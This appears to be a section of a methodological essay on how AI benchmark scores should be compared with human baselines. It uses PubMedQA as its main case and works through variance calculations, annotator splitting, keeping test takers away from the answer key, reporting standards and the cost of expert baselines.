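The missing conclusion may explain much of the rest. Like the student, a model can lose marks for a fair reading of the results that differs from the abstract's conclusion. Reading the abstract more skillfully would not help on those questions, and a better reader might match the answer key less often.

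Giving a current model the conclusions would help distinguish between these explanations. If its score rose to around 90%, missing information would be the main obstacle. If it stayed near 82%, the cause would more likely be wrong labels or the rules for "maybe".

Another approach is to look at the questions that every model misses. Across all four of their benchmarks, Nananukul and Kejriwal flagged questions that all twelve of their main models got wrong and at least eight answered the same way. Those questions are good candidates for rechecking, but models can share a misreading, as people can, so someone still has to read the paper before changing the label.

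If models had remembered more of the conclusions as they grew, their scores should have risen toward 90% instead of leveling off. Either they remember a fairly constant share of these papers, or they remember few of them and rely on the abstract. The plateau doesn't support the idea that the best models now answer mainly from memory.

### Which comparison for which decision?

When a research team needs "yes", "no" or "maybe" labels for thousands of abstracts, the right comparison between models and people depends on what the team would do without a model.

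| What the team would otherwise do | Best model score to use | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Have one medical student label each abstract | 82.2% (Gemini 3 Pro, one answer) | 78.0% |
| Have several students label each abstract and vote | 82.0% (GPT-4 with Medprompt, vote of five) | Not measured |
| Have specialists read each paper and discuss it | Not measured with the full paper | Not measured; 90.4% is the closest |

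If the team would otherwise use one student, a single model answer is the right comparison, and *PubMedQA* gives some support for using the model. The team should still check how the model handles "maybe", since a model can lead in accuracy and fail completely on that label. It should also test some of its own annotators, who may be better or worse than the 2019 student.

The case for the model is much weaker if the alternative is a vote among annotators, because a model that beat one student may still do worse than a vote of three. The team could also pool model answers, and would probably gain more by combining different models than by asking the same one repeatedly, if the models make different mistakes. People and models should get the same worked examples, because the labels on Medprompt's examples show how the annotators applied their rules.

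The third comparison matters when mistakes could do serious harm, for instance if unchecked labels will be used in treatment guidelines. People doing that labeling would have the full paper, including the conclusion, and so could the model. Gemini 3 Pro's 82.2% is 41 questions below the student who saw the conclusions, but that gap reflects a difference in information as well as ability. The comparison also favors the student, who helped write the answer key.

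*PubMedQA*'s answer key can't show that a model is better than the annotation process that produced the key, because that process scores 100% by definition. If both students made the same mistake on a question, a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

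## How can a small budget give a better human reference?

*PubMedQA* bases its human baseline of 78.0% on 500 answers from one medical student. The same number of answers could come from five people who each take 100 questions, or from 50 people who each take ten. Splitting the work gives a better estimate of how well the average annotator does, for only a little more money.

Luck affects a baseline in two ways. The researchers may happen to recruit a strong or weak annotator, and the questions may happen to be easy or hard. If k people answer n questions between them, with each question going to only one person, the variance of their average score is approximately

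variance = σ²/k + p(1 − p)/n

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's true accuracies and p is their average accuracy. Adding people is the only way to reduce σ²/k, whereas every extra answer reduces p(1 − p)/n, whoever gives it. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

Suppose that average accuracy is 78% and that the standard deviation between people, σ, is 4 points. If one person answers all 500 questions, the variance of their score is 4² + 78 × 22/500 = 16 + 3.4 = 19.4, so the standard error is 4.4 points. If five people split the questions, the 16 becomes 3.2 and the standard error drops to 2.6 points. Having one person answer 1,000 questions would double the cost and only reduce the standard error to 4.2 points.

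| People | Questions each | Standard error | 95% margin from the observed spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 4.4 points | Can't be calculated |
| 2 | 250 | 3.4 | ±43 points |
| 5 | 100 | 2.6 | ±7 |
| 10 | 50 | 2.2 | ±5 |
| 25 | 20 | 2.0 | ±4 |

The last column is there because nobody knows σ in advance. Researchers can't estimate it from one person's answers, but with several people they can estimate the standard error from how much the scores differ. Two scores give an estimate too rough to use, and five give a usable one. Ten people are noticeably better than five, if they are easy to recruit.

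Each new person also has to learn the task. The annotators in *Rule Writing or Annotation*, who marked noun phrases, practiced for about 15 minutes and then spent about 20 seconds on each sentence. At that pace, one person needs 185 minutes to practice and give 500 answers. If five people share the 185 minutes, each has time for only about 65 answers after practicing, but the standard error is still 2.9 points instead of 4.4. The best number of answers per person is

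√(cost of preparing one person / cost of one answer × p(1 − p)/σ²)

which comes to about 69 here, so five people is close to ideal for that budget. Longer training is a reason to get more answers from each person, and larger differences between people are a reason to get fewer.

### How much do people differ?

Splitting the work among several people helps most when their scores differ a lot. If the standard deviation between people is 1.1 points, as in *PsycheMME*, using five people instead of one lowers the standard error only from 2.2 to 1.9 points. If it is 10.4 points, as in *OmniVCBench*, the standard error falls from 10.6 to 5.0 points.

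The seven noun-phrase annotators, whose F1 scores ranged from 83.9 to 92.9, were all computer science graduate students without formal training in linguistics. They had all practiced with feedback and marked 500 sentences before the test. The standard automatic system of the time scored 92.0, which would have beaten five of them and lost to two. A team that tested only one annotator could therefore have reported either result. The average of any five of them would have been between 87.9 and 91.0, below the system's score every time. (The system's score comes from a larger test set, so the comparison is approximate.)

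The rise from 81% to 90.2% in *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* suggests that training can matter as much as the choice of person. The annotators judged whether GPT-4's answers to deliberately difficult questions were correct. The paper calls the 81% a majority-vote score, but a vote on 20 questions can only produce multiples of 5%. The 81% is more likely the average of 100 separate judgments, 20 from each of five people, which would make it easier to compare with the 90.2%.

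One of the five people failed the follow-up test. Leaving that person out raises the trained average to 92.5%, so they must have scored about 81% even after training. Excluding people who fail is sensible when they are writing an answer key. In a human baseline, it changes the population from everyone who was trained to everyone who passed, so both averages are worth publishing.

Recruiting more untrained people doesn't remove the mistakes they all share, which the variance formula leaves out. Practice may reduce those mistakes with little loss of precision. If each of five people spends 20 of their 100 answers on practice questions with feedback, the standard error rises only from 2.6 to 2.7 points.

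### Sharing some of the questions

When each question goes to a different person, we can't measure what a vote would have scored. That requires several people to answer each question, so the same budget covers fewer questions. The table assumes the same spread between people as before and uses an earlier example of uneven difficulty, in which people are right 90% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest.

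| How to use 500 answers | Standard error for the average person | Questions available for a five-person vote |
|---|---|---|
| One person answers 500 questions | 4.4 points | 0 |
| Five people answer 100 different questions each | 2.6 | 0 |
| Five people share 50 questions and answer 50 of their own | 3.0 | 50 |
| Five people answer the same 100 questions | 3.4 | 100 |

If five people answer the same 50 questions, researchers can test directly whether a single annotator's score understates what a group can do. A five-person vote adds 4.6 points in this example, but it would add 14.6 if every yes/no question were equally hard. With 50 questions, the standard error of the measured gain is just under 3 points, so the researchers could usually distinguish these two cases.

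In radiology studies, every reader (a doctor interpreting scans) often evaluates every case. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes this as the most efficient design for a given number of readers and cases, but it isn't the most efficient for a given number of answers. Five people answering all 500 questions would give 2,500 answers and a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 2.6 for 500 answers spread across different questions.

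Studies of other kinds of annotation also tend to find that covering more items works better. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rankings of systems were consistently more stable when people rated n documents once than when they rated half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested 15 budgets for labeling emotion in conversations. Spreading labels evenly across items beat concentrating them at every budget, and the difference was statistically significant at 14 of them.

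Those results don't hold for every measure, though. In simulations from *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), more ratings per item worked better for measuring how far models' ratings were from people's, while more items worked better for counting which model won. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters for a set of toxicity judgments rose from 9 to 20 once the simulation tracked each rater's habits across items. These tasks mostly measure opinions, so one rating gives little information about an item. On a question with a fixed answer key, a single answer is either right or wrong, which strengthens the case for spreading answers across more questions.

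### Keeping the test takers away from the key

The two students in *PubMedQA* helped write the answer key used to grade them, which tends to raise their scores. According to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, medical device trials often avoid this by having independent expert clinicians, separate from the readers, set the reference standard.

For a benchmark like *PubMedQA*, two people could write the answer key while seeing the abstracts' conclusions, and new people could then answer the 500 test questions without seeing the conclusions. That takes three answers per question instead of two. A team that can find only three people could rotate them, so that for each third of the questions, a different pair writes the key and the remaining person answers without the conclusions. Each person is then tested only on a key the other two wrote. With the same assumptions as before, the standard error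 is 3.0 points. Rotation doesn't make the key fully independent, because the three may pick up one another's habits while discussing disagreements.

### Measuring the same person in both settings

*HumanVQA* shows how to separate the effect of test conditions from differences between people. Each of its 100 online participants answered 240 questions about pictures, 60 in each of four conditions. They saw the picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after seeing it. Nobody answered the same question twice, but across participants every question appeared in every condition.

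Accuracy was 66.9% when people glimpsed the picture before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and took their time. The 95% interval for the 14-point gap runs from 12.5 to 15.6 points. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people in the harder condition, but only six did in the easier one.

The role swap suggested earlier for *PubMedQA*'s two students works in the same way and could include more people. If ten students each answered 25 questions with the conclusion and 25 different ones without it, the standard error of the gap would be about 3.2 points from 500 answers, assuming that the conclusion helps everyone about equally. *PubMedQA* used 1,000 answers on its test set, but a different person answered in each setting, so the standard error is about 6 points if σ is 4.

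The questions have to be different because people remember what they have read. In radiology studies where the same doctor reads a case twice, researchers often leave at least a month between readings, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. Using different questions avoids this wait.

### Publishing every answer

An average doesn't show which questions people got wrong, so releasing the individual answers makes a small study more useful at almost no cost. *HumanVQA* promises to release all 35,136 responses, along with the condition and reaction time for each. It already reports 18 questions that all eleven of the strongest models answered correctly but at most half of the people did, even in the easiest condition. Nine came from a benchmark about small details in large images, and the paper suggests that those details were too small to see on the screen.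 If so, letting people zoom in would help more than recruiting better annotators.

The files should also identify the annotator who gave each answer, by code instead of name. Without these codes, later researchers can't measure how much annotators differ, test another voting rule, or split the annotators into groups to be scored and groups to supply the answer key.

### What does recent guidance ask for?

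*STREAM (ChemBio)* has a minimum standard and a full-credit standard for each part of a human baseline.

| | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the developers recruited them |
| Results | A suitable summary of human scores | Uncertainty and the reason for choosing that summary |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the developers motivated people and how long a typical question took |

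Developers must also disclose important differences between the human test and the model's test. If they have no human baseline, they must explain why and offer another comparison, such as score thresholds set by a panel of experts.

*STREAM* grades the reporting, not the quality of the study, so a developer could disclose a single annotator and still meet the minimum standard. But it warns that small samples are noisy and recommends that researchers ideally calculate the sample size they need in advance. The variance formula offers a rough way to do that. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with *STREAM* and found noticeable gaps.

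Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind call for a large, representative sample, which is far more demanding. They want to place an AI system within the distribution of human scores, for example above the median or at the 99th percentile, but they don't say how many people that takes. A system would have to beat every one of about 300 randomly chosen people before we could be 95% confident that it outperforms at least 99% of the population.

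Each of those people would also have to answer many questions. Ten answers per person are enough to estimate an average, but one person's score on ten questions has a standard error of 13 points, which is far too large to rank people whose true accuracies differ by about 4 points. With 500 questions, the standard error is 1.9 points. Testing 300 people on 500 questions each would take 150,000 answers.

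### What would experts cost?

*HumanVQA* paid its online participants $14 an hour and gave them at most 140 minutes for 240 questions, so each answer cost no more than about 14 cents. At that price, 150,000 answers would cost around $20,000. *STREAM* includes an invented example in which biology experts earn $200 an hour and take 7.5 minutes per question. That is $25 per answer, or $3.75 million for 150,000 answers.

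A representative sample of adults would be cheaper, but it would serve a different purpose. Burnell and colleagues want to measure general cognitive abilities, so the general public is a sensible reference. A hospital deciding who should read medical abstracts needs to know how well medical students or doctors do. It learns little from how a model ranks among people who have never read a medical abstract.

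Small groups of experts are more realistic. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of radiology studies, found a median of six readers per study, with fewer than ten in 69% of them. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, which used 17 readers, quotes advice to use at least four, preferably more, if the results are meant to apply to other readers and cases.

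At *STREAM*'s illustrative rate, 500 expert answers cost $12,500 whether they come from one person or five. Giving each expert 20 practice questions adds $500 per person, so the total is $13,000 for one expert and $15,000 for five. For the extra $2,000, using five experts would lower the standard error from 4.4 points to 2.6, and each would work for 15 hours instead of 65.
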